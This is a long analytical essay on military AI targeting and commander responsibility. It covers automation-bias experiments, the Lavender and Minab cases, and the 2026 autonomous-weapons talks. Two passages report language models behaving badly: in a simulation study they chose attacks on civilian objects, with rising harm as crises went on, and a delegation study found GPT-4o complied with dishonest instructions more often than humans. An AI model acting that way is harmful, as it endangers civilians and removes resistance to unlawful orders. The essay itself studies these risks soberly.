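People may react differently when the machine takes part in the decision. Salatino and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, asked military cadets to play drone operators and decide whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. The AI's behaviour influenced their decisions, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either of two AI systems. Their sense of agency, measured indirectly, did not follow the same pattern and was stronger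 in morally difficult situations.

People may feel responsible for a machine that carries out their decision, but less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. That would reconcile the two results, but it is only a guess from two experiments with different tasks. If this is right, decision-support systems weaken an officer's feeling of responsibility more than robots under her orders do, which would support Wood's view that decision-support systems can be the greater moral hazard.

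Military life may also change the sense of agency. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* compared junior cadets with civilians. The civilians had a lower sense of agency when they followed orders than when they chose freely, while the cadets' was about equally low in both cases. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study, officer cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even for the victim's sake. Results from students may therefore not apply to military personnel.

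Oimann and Salatino (2025), of the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, ask what such findings mean for the proposal to hold commanders responsible for machines as if the machines were subordinates. In its favour, they note that soldiers readily treat robots as comrades and that working with an autonomous system does not seem to make people less engaged in hard moral decisions. Against it, they cite the evidence that neither those who give orders in a hierarchy nor those who obey them feel much agency. They conclude that this evidence calls for caution but does not rule out the proposal, since armies already hold commanders responsible for human subordinates, however little agency the commanders feel.

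A commander who ordered the strike on the valley without feeling that it was her own act seems no less answerable for the bus. The feeling matters more before the strike, because without it she may check the map less carefully. None of these experiments tested that, since the participants had nothing to check.

### Taking a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's good advice, is called algorithm aversion.

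*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examined both over-reliance on AI and aversion to it among 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore do harm if it teaches officers just enough to make them overconfident.

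Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person saw ten aircraft, each for seven or ten seconds. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. They were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when they had read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they had read that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them. Commanders ought to treat targeting systems in roughly the same way, giving more weight to how well a system has been tested than to whether it is a machine. Members of the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 per cent of the easier trials, and the study concludes that the cadets were less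 prone to this.

The paper suggests that West Point's training may explain the difference, but acknowledges that it cannot prove this. Another possible explanation is that the public had more reason to take advice, because they were worse at telling the aircraft apart. In practice rounds without an adviser, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52 per cent, barely better than chance. The timing may also have mattered, since the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

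Colin Holbrook and colleagues found much heavier reliance in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of images, tried to tell enemies from civilians, and decided whether to fire a drone's missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision most of the time, and their accuracy fell well below what it had been without the robot. They may have changed their minds so often because the images went by quickly and they were unsure of what they had seen. An officer who has 72 seconds to assess a photograph of a roof may be just as unsure.

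Unlike identifying an aircraft, weighing lives may have no right answer. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied how 62 American cadets made such a choice after three months of command exercises with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. Each cadet faced an imaginary war and chose among five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians to the reverse. Sacrificing all the civilians would lead to 4 million deaths in total, and sacrificing all the soldiers would lead to 6 million.

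The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant letting all the civilians die. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answers. They included 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human, so the machine had about as much influence as the person. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again, 16 of them returning to their original answers.

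No group of cadets answered the question again without advice, so some may have changed their answers because they were asked twice. But the result is still worrying for the duty to judge proportionality. The law does not let a commander judge proportionality by counting total deaths, yet nearly half the cadets changed their answers when an adviser made a recommendation on that basis. An army could also install the same biased software in every headquarters, whereas a biased human adviser affects only one.

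These results bear on whether requiring approval from both an officer and a machine protects civilians. In the imaginary test of 1,000 strike files, the second approval cut the system's unlawful strikes from 10 to 3, provided that the officers judged independently. If they deferred to the machine in half the cases where they would otherwise have objected, between 6 and 7 unlawful strikes would go ahead, and the second approval would lose about half its benefit.

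A more accurate machine can make these errors more common. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review which found that people made more of them with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a system get 500 targets right has little reason to check the next one carefully.

### Setting a goal and leaving the rest

People may also use a machine to do what they would be ashamed to do themselves. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, published in *Nature* in 2025, according to Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism*. In one task people reported die rolls that determined their pay. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could leave the report to a machine and only tell it how far to favour profit over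 accuracy, fewer than one in five were honest. Those who had to give the machine explicit rules cheated less than those who only set it a goal.

People who give a machine only a goal can benefit from its cheating without telling it to cheat. Likewise, a commander who tells a drone system to destroy as many rocket launchers as possible never has to say what harm to farm lorries she would accept. If she had to write the rule about lorries, she would probably think about them. This is a reason to prefer something like Devitt's signed directive to a bare statement of purpose, even though armies rightly admire orders that leave the method open. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the researchers said that interfaces should make it harder to hide behind the machine.

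The study also found that human agents were more likely than language models of the time, such as GPT-4o, to refuse openly dishonest instructions. Newer models may behave differently, but the result suggests that an army that replaces people with software could lose some resistance to bad orders.

*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* found a similar effect when people divided money with someone else. Those who involved an AI gave the other person significantly less. Generous people were more likely than selfish ones to involve the AI, perhaps because they found it harder to be selfish in person. An army therefore can't assume that conscientious officers will be the ones who insist on deciding for themselves, because they may be the most relieved to leave a painful choice to the software.

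Cheating for a few cents is very different from bombing a village. A commander doesn't make money from a strike, and an investigator may later read her orders. But she faces other temptations, such as pressure from her superiors to hit more targets by morning.

### Whom the public blames

Markus Kneer and Markus Christen gave people in Japan, Germany and the United States versions of Sparrow's story about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. In some versions, a human pilot committed the crime instead. Oimann and Salatino report that people in Japan held the commander equally responsible in both cases, while Germans and Americans held the commander more responsible when the machine committed it. Participants in all three countries were also quite willing to hold the machine itself morally responsible, which many philosophers consider absurd.

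However, they considered a commander who sent a machine less responsible than a human pilot who committed the crime himself. So when a machine replaces the pilot, the public blames the commander at least as much as before, but blames no human as much as it would have blamed the pilot. This looks like Danaher's retribution gap. It also shows why an army might be tempted to let the public blame the robot, or to use an officer as what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

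The survey suggests that a commander who told the public that the machine had decided would get little sympathy, but a survey cannot establish who deserves blame.

### From the laboratory to a headquarters

Experiments are good for isolating a cause. Because the same people in the shock study commanded both a person and a robot, the difference in how responsible they felt probably came from the robot. Investigators of a real strike can't make this kind of comparison because they can't repeat the strike with a different adviser.

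We cannot infer from experiments how large an effect would be in a real headquarters, or sometimes even in which direction it would go. The cadets in these studies were mostly around 19 to 23 years old and had never commanded a unit in war. They decided alone in a few seconds, whereas a commander may have hours, a legal adviser and a staff who disagree with one another, all of which should help. But she may also be exhausted, under orders to hurry, and afraid that holding back will get her own soldiers killed.

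Mistakes are also likely to be rarer in the field than in the experiments. In the aircraft test, the advice was right or wrong at random, so participants got wrong advice several times in ten rounds. A fielded system might be wrong once in a hundred times, and an officer who hasn't seen an error for a week may be much worse at spotting one. The experiments could therefore underestimate automation bias in war, even if officers are more careful than students.

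The brain measurements are the least useful evidence on the question of duty. In the larger shock study, the researchers left out 11 of the 48 participants because they had ordered too few shocks to provide enough data to average. Excluding them was statistically reasonable, but an army would particularly want to understand the people who hold back.

### When the adviser is a language model

Armies have begun to use language models to draft plans and suggest courses of action, so it also matters how the models choose targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. The models played opposing states and chose actions from a list each turn.

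All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. The strikes also became more harmful as a crisis went on, with the average simulated value for civilian casualties per strike rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

The companies have since replaced these models, and Drinkall did not test versions adapted for military use, so the results are weak evidence about the systems in service at the end of 2026. LLaMA-3.1 chose almost four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini-2.5 in the same scenarios, so whoever picks the model also picks how much legal risk the staff will have to guard against. That person is more likely to be a procurement official than the commander, which strengthens Corn's case for holding such officials to account. The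 method is still useful, because an army could run a similar test on every new version, and commanders could ask to see the results before reading a plan the model had drafted.

The rise in accepted harm is particularly important because officers who find a model's first few suggestions sensible might check later ones less carefully, just as the suggestions get worse.

### Patriot and Lavender

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Horowitz and Kahn trace the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment meant to tell friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. They describe a cascade of human and machine errors, which the units' routine reliance on automated settings made more likely. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that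 the Patriot crew's training had focused on recognising threats rather than identifying false alarms.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses incidents in Army and Navy air defence to argue that this bias can lead even knowledgeable people into obvious errors, and that better training, design and procedures can reduce it. Commanders are responsible for training and routine settings, which shape in advance what a crew will be good at noticing when it has to decide quickly whether a missile is coming at it.

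Trusting machines less would not always help. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and the ship shot the plane down. A commander has to train people to judge when the machine is likely to be right, which is harder than teaching them to be suspicious.

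The facts about Israel's Lavender system are in dispute. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. According to the report, the army had checked a sample and knew that the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. At that rate, the full list would have included about 3,700 people by mistake.

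The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also think the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

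Outsiders can't check how long analysts spent on each file, so Lavender shouldn't be treated as a proven case of automation bias. If commanders did accept a low level of confidence, they had decided how many mistakes to tolerate, and the analysts weren't being misled by the machine. The commanders would be answerable for that decision even if every analyst had done exactly as instructed.

### The Iran campaign and the school in Minab

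The United States used AI for targeting on a much larger scale when it went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Its main tool was the Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data and is made by the American company Palantir. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that 20 people in an Army corps had earlier used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the war with Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. The United States also used Anthropic's AI tools in the operations, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

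On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account of the Pentagon's investigation, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on unnamed officials involved in it. They described small failures that added up, rather than a single catastrophic decision.

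The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and the American target list still classified it as a Guard facility. Satellite images showed new walls and entrances by 2017, and brightly painted walls and a football pitch in 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Before the war, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and left less time to check each one. The staff entered the school into Maven with its old classification, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day.

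So the error began in records that people had failed to correct. But the officials also said that some personnel at Central Command, which carried out the attack, had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Those personnel expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

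If the officials are right, this was the kind of automation bias in which people miss a problem because the machine doesn't flag it. It also resembles the imaginary queue of buildings, where the engineer assumed the officer would check and the officer assumed the score made checking unnecessary. But nobody has published evidence that the AI itself misidentified the school, or that a slower staff without Maven would have caught the wrong entry, which had gone uncorrected for years before the war.

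The Pentagon had cut its teams for reducing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, as the rules on precautions require. It said the failure "went beyond negligence" and found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Department of Defense declined to comment on the report, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

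It is not publicly known which officers, if any, were at fault. In March the Pentagon announced that a general from outside Central Command would lead the investigation (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By mid-October the report had been almost complete for months, but senior officials intended to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. No release had been reported by early December.

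The missing report matters for preventing mistakes as well as for punishment. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether an officer skipped a required check, or whether everyone did their job but no one had been told to find out if the building was still a barracks. In the first case, the army can discipline the officer. In the second, the commanders who designed the process are at fault, and the next target list may contain the same mistake.

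## What have governments agreed or ordered?

No treaty deals with autonomous weapons as a class, although the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines covers one kind. Governments have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. In September 2026 they agreed on elements that a future instrument could contain. In November they gave themselves two years to develop the instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

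The talks concern weapons that strike without a person intervening, so even a strict treaty might not have applied to Minab, where people used software to prepare a target list and then fired the missiles. The CCW also works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. This gives a few reluctant states a lot of influence over the wording.

### From accountability to judgement

In 2019 the group of governmental experts that conducts the talks agreed on eleven guiding principles. One requires humans to keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another places the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control.

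If the first principle means only that someone must answer for an attack afterwards, it requires little of a commander beforehand. An army could send munitions to search a whole province for a week without anyone considering what they might hit, and still comply by court-martialling a colonel later. If "responsibility" includes the duty to decide well, the principle requires much more, but the diplomats could agree on the wording without agreeing on which meaning they intended. By 2023 the group had become more specific. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports its conclusion that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of a weapon's operations, and train operators adequately.

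The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the talks from 2024 to 2026, collected such ideas in a draft that he kept revising. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and covered a commander's judgement, supervision and answerability. A human would have to assess the legal obligations, especially those raised by how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Those responsible for using the weapon would have to be able to anticipate and control its effects by limiting its targets, area, duration and number of engagements. The weapon would not be allowed to change its mission significantly by itself, and either people would have to be able to deactivate it in time or it would have to disable itself. Afterwards, states would have to ensure that individuals were accountable and investigate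 possible violations.

The draft used "should" for most of the measures on judgement and supervision but "must" for accountability, so it was firmest about what happens after people have died. The brigade commander had already taken some of the recommended measures by limiting the munition to armoured vehicles, a set area and forty minutes. It is less clear whether she could "adequately" anticipate its effects, and the draft did not specify how thoroughly she would have had to check the road for traffic.

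Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the sentence about machines and accountability. But it argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered that March, that accountability means nothing without meaningful human control over the weapons. This is a fair objection to any text that covers only accountability. Russia and the United States thought existing law was enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint the same month. In den Bosch told Reuters that other states wanted new rules to close supposed accountability gaps.

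### The fight over paragraph 36

The experts held their last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026, and argued longest about a group of paragraphs on the human role. The central one was paragraph 36 of the draft under discussion. In ICRC (2026), a working paper for the session, the Red Cross had praised the paragraph's specific measures as practical guidance. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the delegates' speeches.

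To win over states that disliked the phrase "human judgement and control", In den Bosch changed it to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because it thought the old order suggested that people must control the weapon continuously while it operates. Pakistan objected that if "human" describes only the judgement, readers may conclude that a machine can control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) also wanted "human" to apply to both control and judgement.

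Finland argued that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can call off the attack, but that an autonomous weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could still abort it. Britain said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a weapon may need. That is true in engineering terms, since a timer can make a munition destroy itself after forty minutes. But the person who sets the timer has a duty to choose the right limit, and the timer cannot take over that duty.

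The next sentence of the paragraph mattered more for commanders. It allowed people to control the weapon directly or indirectly, "provided they determine", from the attack's anticipated effects, that using it will comply with the law of armed conflict. That comes close to a duty of personal performance, since a person has to decide whether the weapon's use would be lawful before it operates.

Israel wanted to remove the requirement for a human determination, telling the meeting that the law does not require one. It proposed that people may exercise control directly or indirectly "provided that the use of [lethal autonomous weapons systems] will comply" with the law. Israel's wording creates a see-to-it duty, so if a munition struck only troop carriers, it would not matter whether anyone had thought about buses.

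Pakistan thought the same clause required too little, because a state could satisfy it by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it had little or no power to restrain the weapon afterwards. Its delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is the ability to act. Suppose the brigade commander had checked the closure an hour before launch and a drone had then shown the bus entering the valley. She would have taken all due care, but she could not have stopped the munition if it had no radio link.

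Ireland proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this seemed to demand constant human control, which is impossible when air defences have seconds to stop an incoming missile. Norway then proposed that people must be able to act on their judgements, "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances". Norway read this as meaning that people must be able to act whenever the law requires a judgement, and based it on the duty of constant care in Article 57.

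Norway's version fits the existing treaty best. Singapore's example is a good reason not to require someone to intervene during a five-second engagement, but that reason does not apply to a munition that circles over a road for twenty-five minutes. The Red Cross took a similar view, telling the meeting that the law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon but does require people to control its effects in the particular attack.

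Delegates also disagreed about the list of measures that followed, such as limits on time and area. The Red Cross called them a minimum and said they were already so general that weakening them further would make them meaningless. Canada considered the measures dependent on context, and Israel wanted the list presented as possible examples. China said human control should be the core of the text, and judgement a part of it, but asked to delete the limits on duration and geographical area and keep only the limit on types of targets. It also found the word "responsible" too subjective when applied to a chain of command. Under China's proposals, a commander would have a strong duty of control in principle but few specified ways to carry it out.

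The year before, the United States had objected that "human judgement and control" was a new term that the law of armed conflict does not require and that states interpret differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It preferred to spell out the core legal rules and the measures that help apply them. According to Pakistan, the United States proposed at the final session that people should give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. Pakistan welcomed this but doubted that the two countries meant the same thing by "give effect".

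Ukraine argued for precision on the grounds that "certain actors" could exploit the lack of a definition of control. Researchers from Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security wanted the text to identify whose judgement matters. They proposed that "those who plan or decide upon an attack", a phrase from Article 57, must be able to anticipate the weapon's effects.

### The report of 4 September

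The delegates had not finished by Friday evening, so In den Bosch proposed that they stop the clock, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. They adopted the report by consensus in the early hours of Saturday, but it is dated Friday. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the report as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

In den Bosch summarised the result the following week for diplomats preparing the November conference, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report characterises the weapons and affirms that the law of armed conflict applies to them. It requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", and specifies how people exercise them. It also contains measures on risk reduction,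 responsibility and accountability. The report kept the reversed word order, and the paragraphs moved up because In den Bosch had deleted an earlier one.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for the loss of the report's references to designing and developing the weapons, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also objects that the text now covers only the law of armed conflict instead of all international law. The phrase from In den Bosch's summary may be a little wider than that, since Norway said during the debate that the phrase would include human rights law to the extent that it applies in war.

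The United Nations transcript for 3 September 2026 records In den Bosch's reasons for some of his changes to the draft. He deleted a paragraph on manufacturing because some states would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened their existing duties. Austria regretted the deletion. In den Bosch also cut a later paragraph down to its essence so that it would not interfere in states' internal matters. Armenia was pleased that the revised draft still contained a responsible human chain of command.

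One small amendment could matter a great deal to commanders. The December draft asked states to ensure that commanders and operators understood a weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects. In den Bosch thought understanding was hard to ensure, so he changed the wording to require only that these things *can* be understood, and his summary of the final report uses the same phrase. A manual explaining how the munition's sensor confuses buses with troop carriers would help to meet that requirement even if no commander read it. Together with the loss of explainability and traceability, the change weakens two things Miller thinks a commander needs, knowing what the weapon can do and being able to find out afterwards why it did something unexpected.

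The report is clearer about which weapons it covers. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, In den Bosch recorded an understanding that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category of target and let it choose within that category, it counts as autonomous. The brigade commander's munition fits the characterisation because she told it to attack armoured vehicles in a box. It might not have if she had found eleven vehicles at a crossing and sent it after those eleven. The distinction is useful because it depends on what a person has already decided rather than on how sophisticated the software is.

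Turkey joined the consensus only after recording its own interpretation of the text. It said that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control in every phase. It also said that "must" in the text reflects only a state's existing duties, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. A text that a state can accept on those terms has probably not changed that state's law, but it may still influence a military lawyer looking for a reasonable standard.

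### Two more years

The Review Conference, which the CCW's members hold every five years, met in Geneva from 16 November. Most states had already voted for stronger rules in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly decides by majority, so no single country can block its resolutions, but they do not bind states. In Resolution 80/57, the Assembly reaffirmed in 2025 that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, and recognised that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances. Stop Killer Robots counted 156 states that voted in favour that year. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee backed a resolution that called for negotiations.

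Support also grew within the CCW. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them voting members of the convention. By halfway through the November conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year.

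In September, Austria argued that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons and that another mandate merely to discuss them would settle nothing. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that Austria was among seven countries that proposed binding negotiations. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It called human control important for obeying the law, but wanted each state to choose the form that control takes. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

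The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group of experts has two years to draft it and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It still wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and limits on the rest. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

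Both reactions are reasonable. For the first time, the group must produce an instrument rather than elements for one. But Russia and the United States opposed binding rules in November and could block them in 2028, because any protocol under the CCW needs consensus. States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one without them, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, though the mine ban has also put some pressure on states that stayed out.

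### Orders and promises

Governments can give their own commanders orders without waiting for a treaty. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials told the UN in 2018 that this does not mean manual control, and that what is appropriate may vary with the weapon and the circumstances. The directive also requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

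The directive also requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before its development and again before forces receive it, unless an exemption applies. The exemptions include some supervised weapons that defend ships and bases, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent. This review is the closest existing policy comes to the "acquisition accountability" that Jenks and Roff want, though it is a system of approvals and not a criminal offence. Reviewers who asked for the munition's test results on civilian vehicles might have done more to protect the bus passengers than anyone in the brigade.

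In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the revision of the directive. The directive's review procedures may matter more than its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". A new version could keep the phrase but shorten the reviews, and commanders would then receive weapons that fewer people had examined. They would have to do more of the checking themselves, probably with less time and expertise. The United States also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command. Officers who specialise in these weapons could develop the shared practice that courts still lack, but a brigade commander who borrows a munition from them may assume that they have already considered local conditions such as the road.

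The British defence ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle. It requires clear human responsibility for AI systems and defined means of controlling them. A 2024 directive provided for Responsible AI Senior Officers within the main defence organisations, which gives an inquiry a named person to question about how an organisation adopted its software. That officer may know nothing about the site of a particular attack, so the commander remains answerable too. At the UN, Britain said the critical thing was to maintain human judgement in applying the law, and that control measures should be a means of putting that judgement into effect.

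In 2019 Australia told the UN that its approach was a "system of control". The controls start with design, testing and legal review, continue through training and rules of engagement, and end with a review after the operation. Like the process Ekelhof describes, this system can work at every stage without anyone considering the attack as a whole. Australia broadly supported the revised draft in September 2026.

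The two largest military powers have also exchanged assurances. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Requiring humans to be "involved" is also a weak condition, which the officer who approved 600 buildings in a shift would have met.

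### What each text leaves with the commander

The table compares these texts by how much they ask of people before, during and after an attack.

| Text | Judgement | Supervision | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | Humans keep responsibility for decisions, undefined | A responsible human chain of command | Machines cannot take it over |
| Draft of December 2025 | A human assesses the legal obligations | Limits on targets, area, time and number of engagements | Individuals must be accountable; states must investigate |
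| Report of September 2026 | Required, directly after "control" | Measures of control, with less about how the weapon must behave | Retained, with some details cut |
| US Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels" | Testing, training and limits on time and area | Left mainly to military law and regulations |
| British policy | Human involvement that suits the context | Throughout the life cycle | Clear human responsibility and named senior officers |
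| Australia's system of control | Spread over several stages | Spread over several stages | Review after the operation |
| US and Chinese statements, November 2026 | Humans "involved", according to Bessent | "Human control", according to China | Not mentioned |

Governments agree most easily on answerability, perhaps because it requires nothing of them until something goes wrong. Supervision is harder to agree on, because a limit on area or time restricts how an army can use a weapon it has paid for. Hardly any state denies that people should use judgement, but states disagree about whether a person has to judge each attack, and none of the texts in the table explicitly assigns that task to the commander.

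The wording from Utrecht may not matter much to a commander whose state has joined Additional Protocol I, since Article 57 already applies to whoever plans or decides upon an attack. It matters more to an army that prefers to count human judgement exercised across the weapon's life cycle. Such an army could cite the careful judgement of the engineer who set the sensor's threshold, the official who approved the tests and the lawyer who reviewed the design. That would not satisfy the Utrecht wording, which would require the brigade commander and the staff officer who drew the box to be able to anticipate what the munition would do if a bus came down the road.
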